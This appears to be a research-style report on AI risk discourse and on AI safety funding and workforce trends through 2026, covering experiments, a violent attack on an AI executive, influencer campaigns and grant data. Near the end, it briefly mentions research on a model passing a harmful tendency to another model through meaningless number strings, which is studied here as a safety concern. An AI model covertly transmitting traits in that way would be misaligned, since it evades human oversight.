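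Trump made one of the better objections to the capture theory. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to mock their business sense, but if he is right that the regulation could bankrupt them, it can't be a clever way for them to make money. The industry's political spending is also hard to explain as part of one plot. Brockman, OpenAI's president, has links to Build American AI, which attacks "AI doomerism". If OpenAI's leaders were working together to frighten governments into regulating their rivals, he would have little reason to be connected with a group that tells governments not to be frightened.

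### Does it distract from present harms?

Researchers have tested this charge more directly than the others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how much it would matter.

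People who read headlines about extinction mostly didn't come to care less about bias, misinformation and job losses, which they should have if such stories were a distraction. The headlines raised belief in AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not lower belief in its capacity to cause immediate harm. In the first study, they raised that belief too, by 0.18 points. In every group of the third study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

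The exception was a result in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would appear significant by chance even if no effect existed. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It also did not recur in the third study, which had 4,800 participants, so it was probably a fluke.

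The experiments measured concern, which is only part of what worries the critics. A participant can give every danger a high rating, but a parliamentary committee has to choose which bill to discuss first. Participants also read only a handful of headlines before giving their ratings, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Hoes was suitably careful when she said, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

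Data on attention and money are available from outside the laboratory, at least for 2023. After the wave of alarm that spring, Google searches for well-known critics of AI's present harms, such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, were generally about as common as before or more common. Several critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a statistical comparison of search terms beginning in January 2022, when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and interest in copyright fell by the same amount. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

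Those estimates depend on the strong assumption that nothing apart from general interest in AI affected both kinds of search. A single popular documentary or scandal could make it false. Totals can also rise while the share falls, because interest in everything to do with AI was growing that year.

Grants followed a similar pattern. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have begun before the alarm. The clearest sign of crowding out came at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four discussions of risk were about extreme dangers.

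Some supporters of the distraction charge have also had something to gain from it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges. Meta was releasing its models openly at the time and had good reason to fear rules aimed at extreme risks. At least one large AI company thus benefited from talking about present harms, the reverse of the strategy Kayser-Bril describes.

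### Does it incite violence?

The main evidence here is a criminal case. At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. Prosecutors say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to charges including attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

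A White House figure was among those who blamed the safety movement, saying that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The same report mentions a Substack account in the suspect's name with posts about human extinction, which investigators had not yet fully examined.

The suspect had only a slight connection to the movement. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, said he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, although the group flagged one as ambiguous (OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026)). The Decoder (2026) reported that he wrote there in December that "it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack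 and said he had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

If prosecutors are right about who threw the bomb, fear of AI probably gave him his reason. That doesn't amount to incitement, which requires somebody to encourage the act, and in the known exchange a moderator discouraged it. The movement still can't dismiss the problem, because if enough people hear that a few executives are about to kill everyone, one of them may conclude that violence is self-defence, even if every speaker rejects it. Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", as quoted by Fortune (2026). An attack by one listener is a reason for speakers to choose their words carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger exists.

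### Is the backlash a paid campaign too?

Tyler Johnston examined the critics much as Thayer had examined the safety movement. After Coxon's resignation, he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine predated the resignation, and each rose sharply right after it.

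Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the government. Johnston names Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups affiliated with the industry, and Alliance For The Future, which opposes regulation and doesn't disclose its donors. He also names Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and the White House. But he found that people with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and the "Health Ranger" Mike Adams, also posted heavily. A few critics on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, dismissed the fears as industry hype.

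One of the nine lines was criticism of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A longer example is Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), which compares safety evaluators to the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, objects to the political views of METR's chief executive and to METR's work with RAND, a research organisation that gets over half its money from the federal government. These objections are reasons to ask who should oversee AI companies, but they don't show that any of METR's tests gave a wrong result.

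Johnston's evidence has the same gap as Thayer's. Coordination would produce a burst of similar posts after a huge news story, but so would many people reacting to the story on their own. He also searched for particular attacks and then studied the accounts that made them. This can show that industry-linked accounts were active, but not what share of all criticism they produced or whether the criticism would have spread without them.

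Evidence of payment is stronger for some longer-running campaigns. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, concluded that over 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". These campaigns had run for more than a year, apparently through a marketing company called Urban Legend. Most posts carried no sign of sponsorship, but one disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Most of the payments are therefore inferred, and they can't explain why unpaid critics joined in.

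Johnston has a stake in the dispute, since he founded The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for tighter oversight of AI companies and shares its social media accounts with Model Republic. He concedes that the safety movement has many well-funded groups and also deserves scepticism. His charge that the critics are running a "concerted messaging campaign" is about as well supported as the one they make against him. Both sides have wealthy backers and pay people to spread their message, but also have many supporters who would say the same things unpaid.

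## Does money for AI safety research follow public attention?

Money for AI safety research has mostly not followed public attention. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, increased its grants for catastrophic risks more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, when AI's dangers were rarely in the news. Those grants hardly grew in 2023, when alarm peaked. Its AI giving doubled in 2025, during a backlash. Hostile attention seems to have affected which projects get funded more than it affected total funding.

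### From $1.75 million to $1.85 billion

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme. The Centre for Effective Altruism later estimated that the whole AI safety field had spent $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at two institutes. Musk's gift would have covered more than five years of spending at that rate.

Musk also said he donated because he was alarmed, which few later donors have said. He had just attended the institute's conference on the future of AI, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that he advised. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying of that month's open letter, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them, so by his own account he was responding to specialists rather than newspapers.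 He had also been giving warnings himself since 2014.

The money took years to reach researchers. CEA assumed that the grantees spent none of it in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. So even when a donor reacts to public alarm within days, the reaction may not appear in spending figures until the alarm has passed.

No single source covers the years since then. The table combines CEA's estimates with figures Stephen McAleese collected in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* and totals from Manifund. The 2018 figure comes from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field's research directions.

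| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by groups that work on existential risk from AI |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | The same |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | The same |
| 2017 | $9.1 million | The same (forecast) |
| 2018 | $0.4 million | AI governance only |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Spending within effective altruism |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | The philosopher Toby Ord's range for all work on AI risk |
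| 2021 | $19.6 million | Two cryptocurrency donors' gifts to one institute |
| 2022 | $32 million | One fund, February to August |
| 2023 | About $80 million | Three large funds |
| 2024 | $111 million | Main funders, with AI safety defined narrowly |
| 2025 | $570 million | Thirteen funders, with AI safety defined broadly |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | The same funders (expected) |

The rows for 2018, 2021 and 2022 are incomplete, so a line through all thirteen rows would show drops in funding that never happened. Large grants also distort the totals for single years. In 2021, for example, Coefficient gave one Berkeley research centre $11 million to spend over five years.

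The apparent fivefold jump from 2024 to 2025 is mostly a change of definition. For 2024, Coefficient alone has at least four totals:

- **$28 million** in technical safety grants, which *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found in the public database that October
- **$46 million** in technical safety grants over the whole year, from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026)
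- **$63.6 million** for AI safety, by McAleese's count
- **$168 million** for technical safety, security and training people for the field, from Coefficient's own post of September 2026

The last figure is six times the first. It is the right one to compare with Coefficient's $351 million for 2025, because both figures come from the same post and cover the same work. By that comparison, giving roughly doubled.

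Sources differ on what Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 covers. Manifund describes it as an allocation to catastrophic risks in general, but Coefficient Giving applies the figure to AI alone and lists more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. Even if the $1 billion included that biosecurity money, about $850 million would remain for AI, 2.4 times the 2025 figure.

### Growth through a backlash

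Coefficient's AI commitments rose 109% between 2024 and 2025, and its technical safety grants more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million. The backlash grew over the same period, from the veto of California's safety bill to David Sacks's attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Giving by smaller funds fell. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million, down from $41 million, and 86% of the $35 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million and has since closed. Its managers blamed several things, including institutional friction over certain kinds of grants, but not public hostility. Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together still gave about 85% more in 2025 than in 2024.

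Some grantees did very well. In 2025, FAR.AI obtained commitments of over $30 million from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and others (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

Funding grew even faster in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Jacob Coxon's thread came a week later, so it can't have caused those grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total rose to $64 million. Nearly all of that increase came from Dustin Moskovitz, who gave $29 million, since Jaan Tallinn's share was close to the fund's entire total for the year before. Two of the field's best-known funds therefore grew largely because Moskovitz gave more.

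The table below compares money with attention, using a single definition within each row. The rows after the first all describe Coefficient.

| Period | Public attention | Change in money |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2016 | A small wave of warnings | Spending by the field grew 3.7 times |
| 2019 to 2022 | Low | Grants for catastrophic risks grew more than 7 times |
| 2022 to 2023 | A very large rise | The same grants barely grew |
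| 2023 to 2024 | Concern fell and opponents organised | AI safety grants grew by 38% |
| 2024 to 2025 | Concern recovered and opponents gained power | AI commitments doubled |
| 2025 to 2026 | Concern was flat until September | AI commitments are expected to grow about 2.8 times |

Only the first and fifth of the six rows fit the idea that money follows attention. Six periods are too few for a statistical test, and five of them describe one organisation that spends mainly one couple's fortune. They can show that attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for funding growth, but they can't rule out a smaller or slower effect.

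The best argument that money does follow public attention is that it may follow with a delay. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Coefficient's chief executive, Berger (2024), wrote that the 2023 expansion had been more about hiring than grants, and that the new staff would allow more giving in later years. The 2025 grants may therefore be partly a result of decisions made in 2023, when AI was prominent in the news. Whether they support this argument depends on why Coefficient decided to expand.

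### The FTX collapse

The other major event of that period was the failure of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. In February 2022 he had launched the Future Fund, which promised large sums for reducing catastrophic risks. McAleese estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety by August. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* puts the FTX Foundation's giving to all causes at $160 million by September, and includes a guess that between half and four-fifths of that went to work for the long-term future.

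FTX, a donor to AI safety research, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Some grantees never received money they had planned around, and others had to return money they had received. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. A funding chart that changes direction at the end of 2022 therefore can't show by itself whether the cause was the loss of FTX's money or the release of ChatGPT.

Berger's explanation of Coefficient's response assumes that the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its funding *F*. If that good is *k* ln *F*, the next dollar is worth *k*/*F*. Halving *F* doubles the value of the next dollar, because the best unfunded projects are now better. Coefficient had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually. The collapse cut Coefficient's forecast of future funding by more than half, so it judged that its own next dollar would do more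 than twice as much good.

By the same formula, a wave of alarm could make this kind of donor give less. If news coverage brought in other donors and doubled *F*, Coefficient's next dollar would be worth half as much. Berger found that people were talking about AI risk much more, but that hardly any other philanthropists were funding work on it, so the attention gave Coefficient no reason to give less.

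He also thought there was reason to give more, since new laws, summits and government institutes had widened what politicians considered possible and made policy work more promising. This is the clearest statement by a major funder that the alarm of 2023 affected its plans. But he called the salience of AI a "more complicated consideration" than the other two he listed, the FTX collapse and a fall in Coefficient's assets. The review had also begun at the end of 2022, months before the open letters. It ended with a plan to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over several years, if good enough projects appeared.

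For a while, money for technical safety research, at least, did not follow public attention. Coefficient's technical safety grants peaked in 2022 and then declined, according to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. Excluding grants for evaluations, which test what models can do, they were down by about 80% in 2024. The analysis is quick, contains acknowledged errors and ends in October, but the decline it found is consistent with Berger's later view, in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), that spending on technical safety had been too slow. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. Funding for the research most directly concerned with the dangers of AI therefore shrank during the largest public alarm about AI in history, for reasons internal to one funder.

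In that post, Berger also described an organised lobby against safety rules, admitted that he had not predicted its strength, and wondered whether advocates had overstepped. The backlash didn't persuade him to spend less on research, and he then announced a call for proposals worth at least $40 million.

Money for policy work may have been more sensitive to attention. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that annual funding for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, a 46-fold increase, and connects this with ChatGPT. The two figures don't establish that connection, because funding that slightly more than doubled every year would have produced the same increase. It would have reached $8 or $9 million in 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

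### Richer donors

Coefficient's money originally came from Facebook, now Meta. During 2022 its available assets fell by about half, largely because of Meta's share price, and by early 2024 they had recovered half of the loss. Coefficient still recommended more than $650 million across all causes in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, so its funding that year did not depend simply on its wealth.

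Wealth still affected funding. Coefficient Giving had intended to double its giving, to around $800 million, but changed its plans mid-year because of the stock market, according to its *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. However, *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, a section of the post on FTX money, plots Moskovitz's fortune against Coefficient's grants and finds little correlation. One would expect this from a donor who intends to give away nearly everything in his lifetime and can ignore a bad year.

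AI safety was also better protected from the losses than global health. Many health charities are about equally cost-effective, so a small rise in the standard for grants excludes many of them. Berger thought projects on catastrophic risks varied much more, with some far above any plausible standard. When assets fell, Coefficient cut its support for charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly evaluates health programmes, to $100 million a year.

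By 2026 the donors were also giving more to causes other than AI. In July Coefficient promised $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, compared with $87 million in 2024, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026). GiveWell expects its total grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient's biosecurity grants had already grown from $30 million to $65 million in 2025, almost exactly the same rate of growth as its AI grants.

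This comparison is strong evidence that alarm about AI doesn't explain the growth. There was no wave of headlines about malaria in 2026, yet support for GiveWell's charities grew about elevenfold in two years, while support for AI safety grew about sixfold. The simplest explanation is that Cari Tuna and Moskovitz decided to give faster. Coefficient's letter of March 2026 describes their foundation, Good Ventures, as eager to accelerate. The comparison isn't perfect, because government cuts to foreign aid were a separate reason for global health funding to grow.

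Donors' shares in AI companies may also have affected their giving. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic, whose value rose enormously. Anthropic didn't sell shares to the public until November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, and Coefficient had made its large commitments by September. But rising paper wealth could still have made the donors more generous. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though the pledge isn't legally binding. The prospect of new donors is one of Coefficient's reasons for spending now.

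### Progress in AI

In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient says it tripled technical grants in 2025 mainly because better models had made safety research easier. Researchers could run experiments on behaviour they had previously only been able to theorise about. By then, in Coefficient's view, they knew what to work on and mainly lacked money and staff.

Berger's history fits this account. Smith (2026) notes in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Berger joined the organisation to work on global health and was somewhat sceptical of its interest in AI. In the letter, Berger wrote that he had begun each recent year half expecting AI to slow down, and that colleagues who predicted rapid progress had been right more often than he had.

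Coefficient also warned in the letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. Six months later, it was on course to almost triple that giving. Public opinion doesn't explain the change, since the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society stayed near 46% from mid-2025 to spring 2026. Coefficient had removed steps from its grant approval process that spring, and it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. It doesn't cite July's attack on Hugging Face as a reason for spending more.

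Grantmakers' stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because few would want to write that they were following the news and some may not notice that they are. Progress in AI also raises the value of AI shares, so the same event can make a donor both richer and more worried. The dates and the comparison with global health are stronger evidence than the stated reasons, but all three suggest that public attention played a minor part.

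Money has also produced attention. In April 2023 Coefficient gave the Center for AI Safety $4 million for general support, and at the end of May the centre published its statement on extinction. Berger later listed the statement's worldwide headlines among the results of Coefficient's early funding. The grant came before the alarm, but a chart of annual totals would show funding and attention rising together.

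The September 2026 wave may turn out differently. Six days after Coxon's thread, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, announced $5 million the next day. At least Beckers's commitment was probably in preparation before the thread, since donors rarely assemble €50 million in six days and his foundation had supported AI safety groups since 2023.

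### What moves money in medical research

Researchers have studied similar questions about disease funding for much longer. Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999), in *The Relation between Funding by the National Institutes of Health and the Burden of Disease*, compared American research spending on 29 conditions with several measures of harm. The best predictor was the number of healthy years of life lost to a disease, which had a correlation of 0.62 with funding and so accounted for about 38% of the variation. AIDS and breast cancer, which both had famous campaigns, received more than predicted. Part of the gap could be because some diseases are easier to study than others.

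In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best (2012) followed 53 diseases over 19 years, so she could check what happened after advocates became active. Diseases with more lobbying gained federal research money. She studied organised advocacy, not news coverage, and the two can differ greatly because a patients' group can lobby the same committee every year whether or not journalists are interested.

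Mass attention can also raise money directly. In the summer of 2014, people filmed themselves pouring ice water over their heads to support research into the nerve disease ALS, and the ALS Association received about $115 million.

AI safety has had little money from small donors or government. McAleese estimated that members of Giving What We Can, who pledge a tenth of their income to charity, gave the field about $1 million a year. Without many small donors, a viral post can't quickly raise a research budget. The medical evidence is more relevant to government funding, where lobbyists can reach the legislators who decide.

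### How reputation affects grants

Grantmakers respond to hostile attention when it threatens their reputation or that of their grantees. The best-documented example at Coefficient is Wytham Abbey, a large house near Oxford that it helped pay for as a venue for conferences on catastrophic risks. Critics mocked the house as a castle for effective altruists. Berger wrote in 2024 that he regretted not objecting to the purchase, because it had harmed the reputations of people who had nothing to do with it, and that he now wanted a higher standard for anything that might look extravagant. Coefficient also asked the owner to sell the house, but Berger gave cost-effectiveness as the reason.

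Later in 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could have feelings, outreach to school pupils, and organisations in the rationality community, an online movement concerned with clear thinking. Fear of embarrassment, limited staff time, or a judgement that the work was less useful could each explain parts of this list, but the list alone isn't enough to tell which did. Whatever the reasons, the effect on grantees was large because no other funder was big enough to replace Good Ventures.

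The Survival and Flourishing Fund has been more explicit that reputation, or at least public conduct, can affect funding. In 2026 the company that runs its grant rounds said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. This came after the attack on Sam Altman's home and the accusations that followed, although the company doesn't name the attack as the reason. On 3 October the fund withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher because of public statements that it called objectionable and contrary to its values.

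Manifund attributes the fund's new advisory panel to trouble inside the grant process rather than to outside critics. Some projects that the fund's own evaluators had recommended did not go forward, and the "backlash" that the fund's managers mention came from those evaluators. The panel consists of nine organisations that give non-binding opinions on grants whose benefits and harms are in dispute, and in 2026 the fund asked them to review 30 to 35 proposals. One member is the Foundation for American Innovation, a Republican-leaning think tank of the kind that Good Ventures had stopped supporting.

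On 22 October 2026, Coefficient and Good Ventures decided that by default they would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. They say they want to keep their policy funding independent of any financial interest in companies that the policies would affect. Six weeks earlier, Parker Thayer had drawn attention to the donors' investments in Anthropic. The decision addresses that kind of criticism, but Coefficient doesn't say that the criticism prompted it. The rule covers these new investments and doesn't settle what will happen to Moskovitz's and Tallinn's earlier ones.

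Astralis, a foundation based in Britain and Sweden, has similar protection in its rules. It takes no money from large AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. It expected to distribute about $100 million in 2026, so a funder can apparently turn down large sources of money and still grow.

None of these measures reduced total funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund issued its rule on inflammatory work in the year it gave more than ever before. But unpopular or politically awkward projects may lose support from several cautious funders at once, even though the field as a whole has plenty of money.

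### Government money

Governments have followed attention more closely than philanthropists have. On 24 April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, a month after the letter calling for a pause and five weeks before the statement on extinction. The funding could have been a response to ChatGPT and the first alarm, but not to the extinction statement.

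The taskforce became the AI Security Institute, whose annual budget is due to fall 9%, from £66 million to £60 million, and then stay flat. With inflation at 2%, the £60 million in the last year would buy about 6% less than in the first. The institute has outlasted the peak in public attention but stopped growing, much as Downs would have expected, while private funding multiplied over the same period.

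The institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for outside researchers, combines public and private money. Its backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropies, and OpenAI has pledged about a fifth of the total. Including the project in both the government's budget and the donors' totals would count the same money twice.

The United States has spent much less on its equivalent. In March 2024 Senator Chuck Schumer announced $10 million to set up the American AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, put $20 million into AI safety over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Coefficient.

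Official hostility hasn't ended this work. Two months after President Trump's "hoax" posts, the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, were taking applications for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Awards were about $1.5 million each, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was helping run the programme. A party leader's statements evidently don't quickly change what every research office funds, although the next budget could still be smaller.

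### Company money

Companies have made their most visible promises when attention was high. In July 2023, weeks after the extinction statement, OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling superintelligent AI. The following May, *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team doing this work, that the company had never provided the computing power. In October 2023, a week before the British government's AI summit, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, announced a safety fund of more than $10 million. OpenAI announced $10 million in research grants that December. The forum's fund made its latest grants in December 2025 and now appears to be closing.

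Spending inside the companies is harder to track. McAleese estimates it at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, but the estimate relies on old data. The January 2024 version of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists 164 employees at Anthropic, of whom between 10 and 40 worked on safety. Anthropic is now worth more than a trillion dollars, so measuring a trend from McAleese's estimate would require a new count of staff.

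The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become the second-largest philanthropic funder. Manifund expects it to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people as well as model safety. By 1 November it had not published a list of those grants, so outsiders can't check how much will go to AI safety research. Without the foundation, the expected total for 2026 falls from $1.85 billion to $1.6 billion.

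Nvidia's contribution is also difficult to value. In October 2026 it promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, more than half of the AI Security Institute's annual budget. But Nvidia sells the chips and set the price, and if it values the computing time at what a customer would pay, the gift costs it less than $250 million.

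## Does alarm bring researchers into the field, and does backlash drive them away?

Alarm about AI seems to attract applicants more readily than it produces researchers. The number of people working on AI safety has grown quickly since 2022, but the founding dates of organizations show no sign that technical research sped up after the alarm of 2023, though policy and advocacy groups did multiply. The evidence that backlash has driven people away is mostly anecdotal, and several of the best-known researchers to leave AI companies kept working on AI safety elsewhere.

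### How many people work on AI safety?

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked in technical AI safety research and 100 in the rest of the field, mainly policy, governance and advocacy. By September 2025 his estimates had risen to about 600 and 500. The total grew by about 40% a year, technical research by 26% and the rest by 71%. He counts two half-time workers as one full-time worker.

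McAleese searched for organisations, looked at their websites and their staff's LinkedIn profiles, and made an informed guess at how many people worked on AI safety at each. He counted few people at AI companies. His technical count had 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, about 15% of the technical total. Several researchers told him his numbers were too low. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another pointed out that he had missed Chinese institutes and academics who do safety work without calling it that. He also counted too many people in some places, such as 25 at a Cambridge research centre where, according to someone who works there, only about a quarter of the work was relevant.

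EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites a much broader estimate of "several thousand people", which includes researchers at the large companies and universities. The estimate comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers service that recruits for the field. The same page gives totals of 650 for 2023 and 900 for 2024. These look interpolated, because they rise in nearly even steps from McAleese's first count to his second, so they can't show when growth sped up.

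If the narrow count kept growing by 25% to 40% a year, it would have reached roughly 1,400 to 1,550 by the autumn of 2026, though hiring may well have been faster. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs free courses on AI safety, grew from 6 to 20 people in six months. 80,000 Hours had 50 staff, according to its *Half-year update* (2026). Both organisations are recruiters, so their growth reflects recruiting effort rather than the number of researchers found.

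### Did growth speed up after 2023?

One way to look for an effect of the 2023 alarm is to compare later headcounts with McAleese's older model, which he fitted in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It predicted 484 technical workers in 2025, and he first counted 620, or 28% more. However, his count included organisations that he had left out in 2022, some of which already existed then, and these could account for the whole gap. He also now assumes that every organisation has had its present size since the year it began. This gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, so his curve is a poor guide to when people joined.

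The founding dates in his lists are firmer. By a tally of those dates, 23 technical groups started in 2021 or 2022 and 25 in 2023 or 2024, almost no change. Over the same periods, the number of new groups working on policy, governance and advocacy rose from 6 to 18. The 18 include the British government's institute, the European Union's AI Office, and campaigners such as PauseAI and ControlAI.

The lists probably leave out many groups that failed early, and some new groups are spin-offs from old ones. Still, the contrast fits what happened after 2022, when Coefficient's technical safety grants shrank while new laws and summits made policy work look more promising. The number of researchers with an "AI governance" label on Google Scholar also rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, though some may have just relabeled their existing work.

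### Applicants and places

MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for about twelve weeks, is the best-documented way into technical research. Between 2023 and 2026 its applications grew more than twice as fast as its places.

| | Summer 2023 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 461 | 2,203 | 4.8 times |
| Places | 60 | 126 offers | 2.1 times |
| Mentors | 15 | About 100 | 6.7 times |
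| Applicants per place | 7.7 | 17.5 | 2.3 times |

The 2023 figures come from Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, and the later ones from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. The first column is an imperfect baseline because people applied for that summer's places around the time of the alarm. In 2026, MATS also replaced separate reviews by each group of mentors with a central review.

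More applicants lead to more researchers only when there are places left after all the suitable applicants have been accepted. In summer 2026, MATS had at least 189 suitable applicants, the number mentors put on their ranked lists. It made 126 offers, which filled its places, and put the other 63 people on a waiting list. It had already cut 1,187 people, using scores from a language model, to bring the pool down to a size that mentors could review. Doubling the number of applicants would not have added any researchers, although it might have improved the quality of those who got in.

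Fellowship places require money as well as mentors' time. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers each fellow $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing, so one fellow can cost over $60,000 before housing, meals and travel. Mentors look less scarce than they were, since their number grew faster than applications. Each mentor took four people on average in 2023 and just over one in 2026.

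Small grants are also oversubscribed. A $1 million round by a new platform, grantmaking.ai, drew 581 applications, according to Manifund. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but the money covered only 33.

The effect of alarm on hiring for permanent jobs is harder to judge. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article based on 25 interviews, mentions an organisation that received 670 applications for one post, but interviewees also described posts that stayed open for months. Some employers said that impressive applicants did badly in practical tests, and others preferred to leave a post empty than risk a wrong hire. If employers set the bar high enough, *sA* can be smaller than *K* even with hundreds of applicants. More alarm would help such an employer only if it reached experienced people who need little supervision, who are the hardest for the field to recruit.

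Online courses can expand more easily than fellowships. BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, so the biggest jump came in a year when public concern was falling. The total had passed 10,000 by late 2026. That leaves a little over 5,200 for 2025 and 2026 together, which suggests a slower pace than in 2024 unless "over 10,000" is a large understatement. These figures also depend on how many courses BlueDot could run. The only figure for applications is in BlueDot Impact's *Announcing Incubator Week v2*, which mentions more than 2,000, apparently for the two courses that feed its incubator for new organisations. The incubator has had 50 participants.

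AI companies run their own programmes for people entering the field. Fellows at Anthropic, for example, studied how one model can pass a preference or a harmful tendency to another through apparently meaningless strings of numbers. Such programmes add places that don't depend on philanthropists, but the company decides how many. Without yearly application figures, we can't tell from these programmes whether alarm raised interest.

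### Too late for the winter intake

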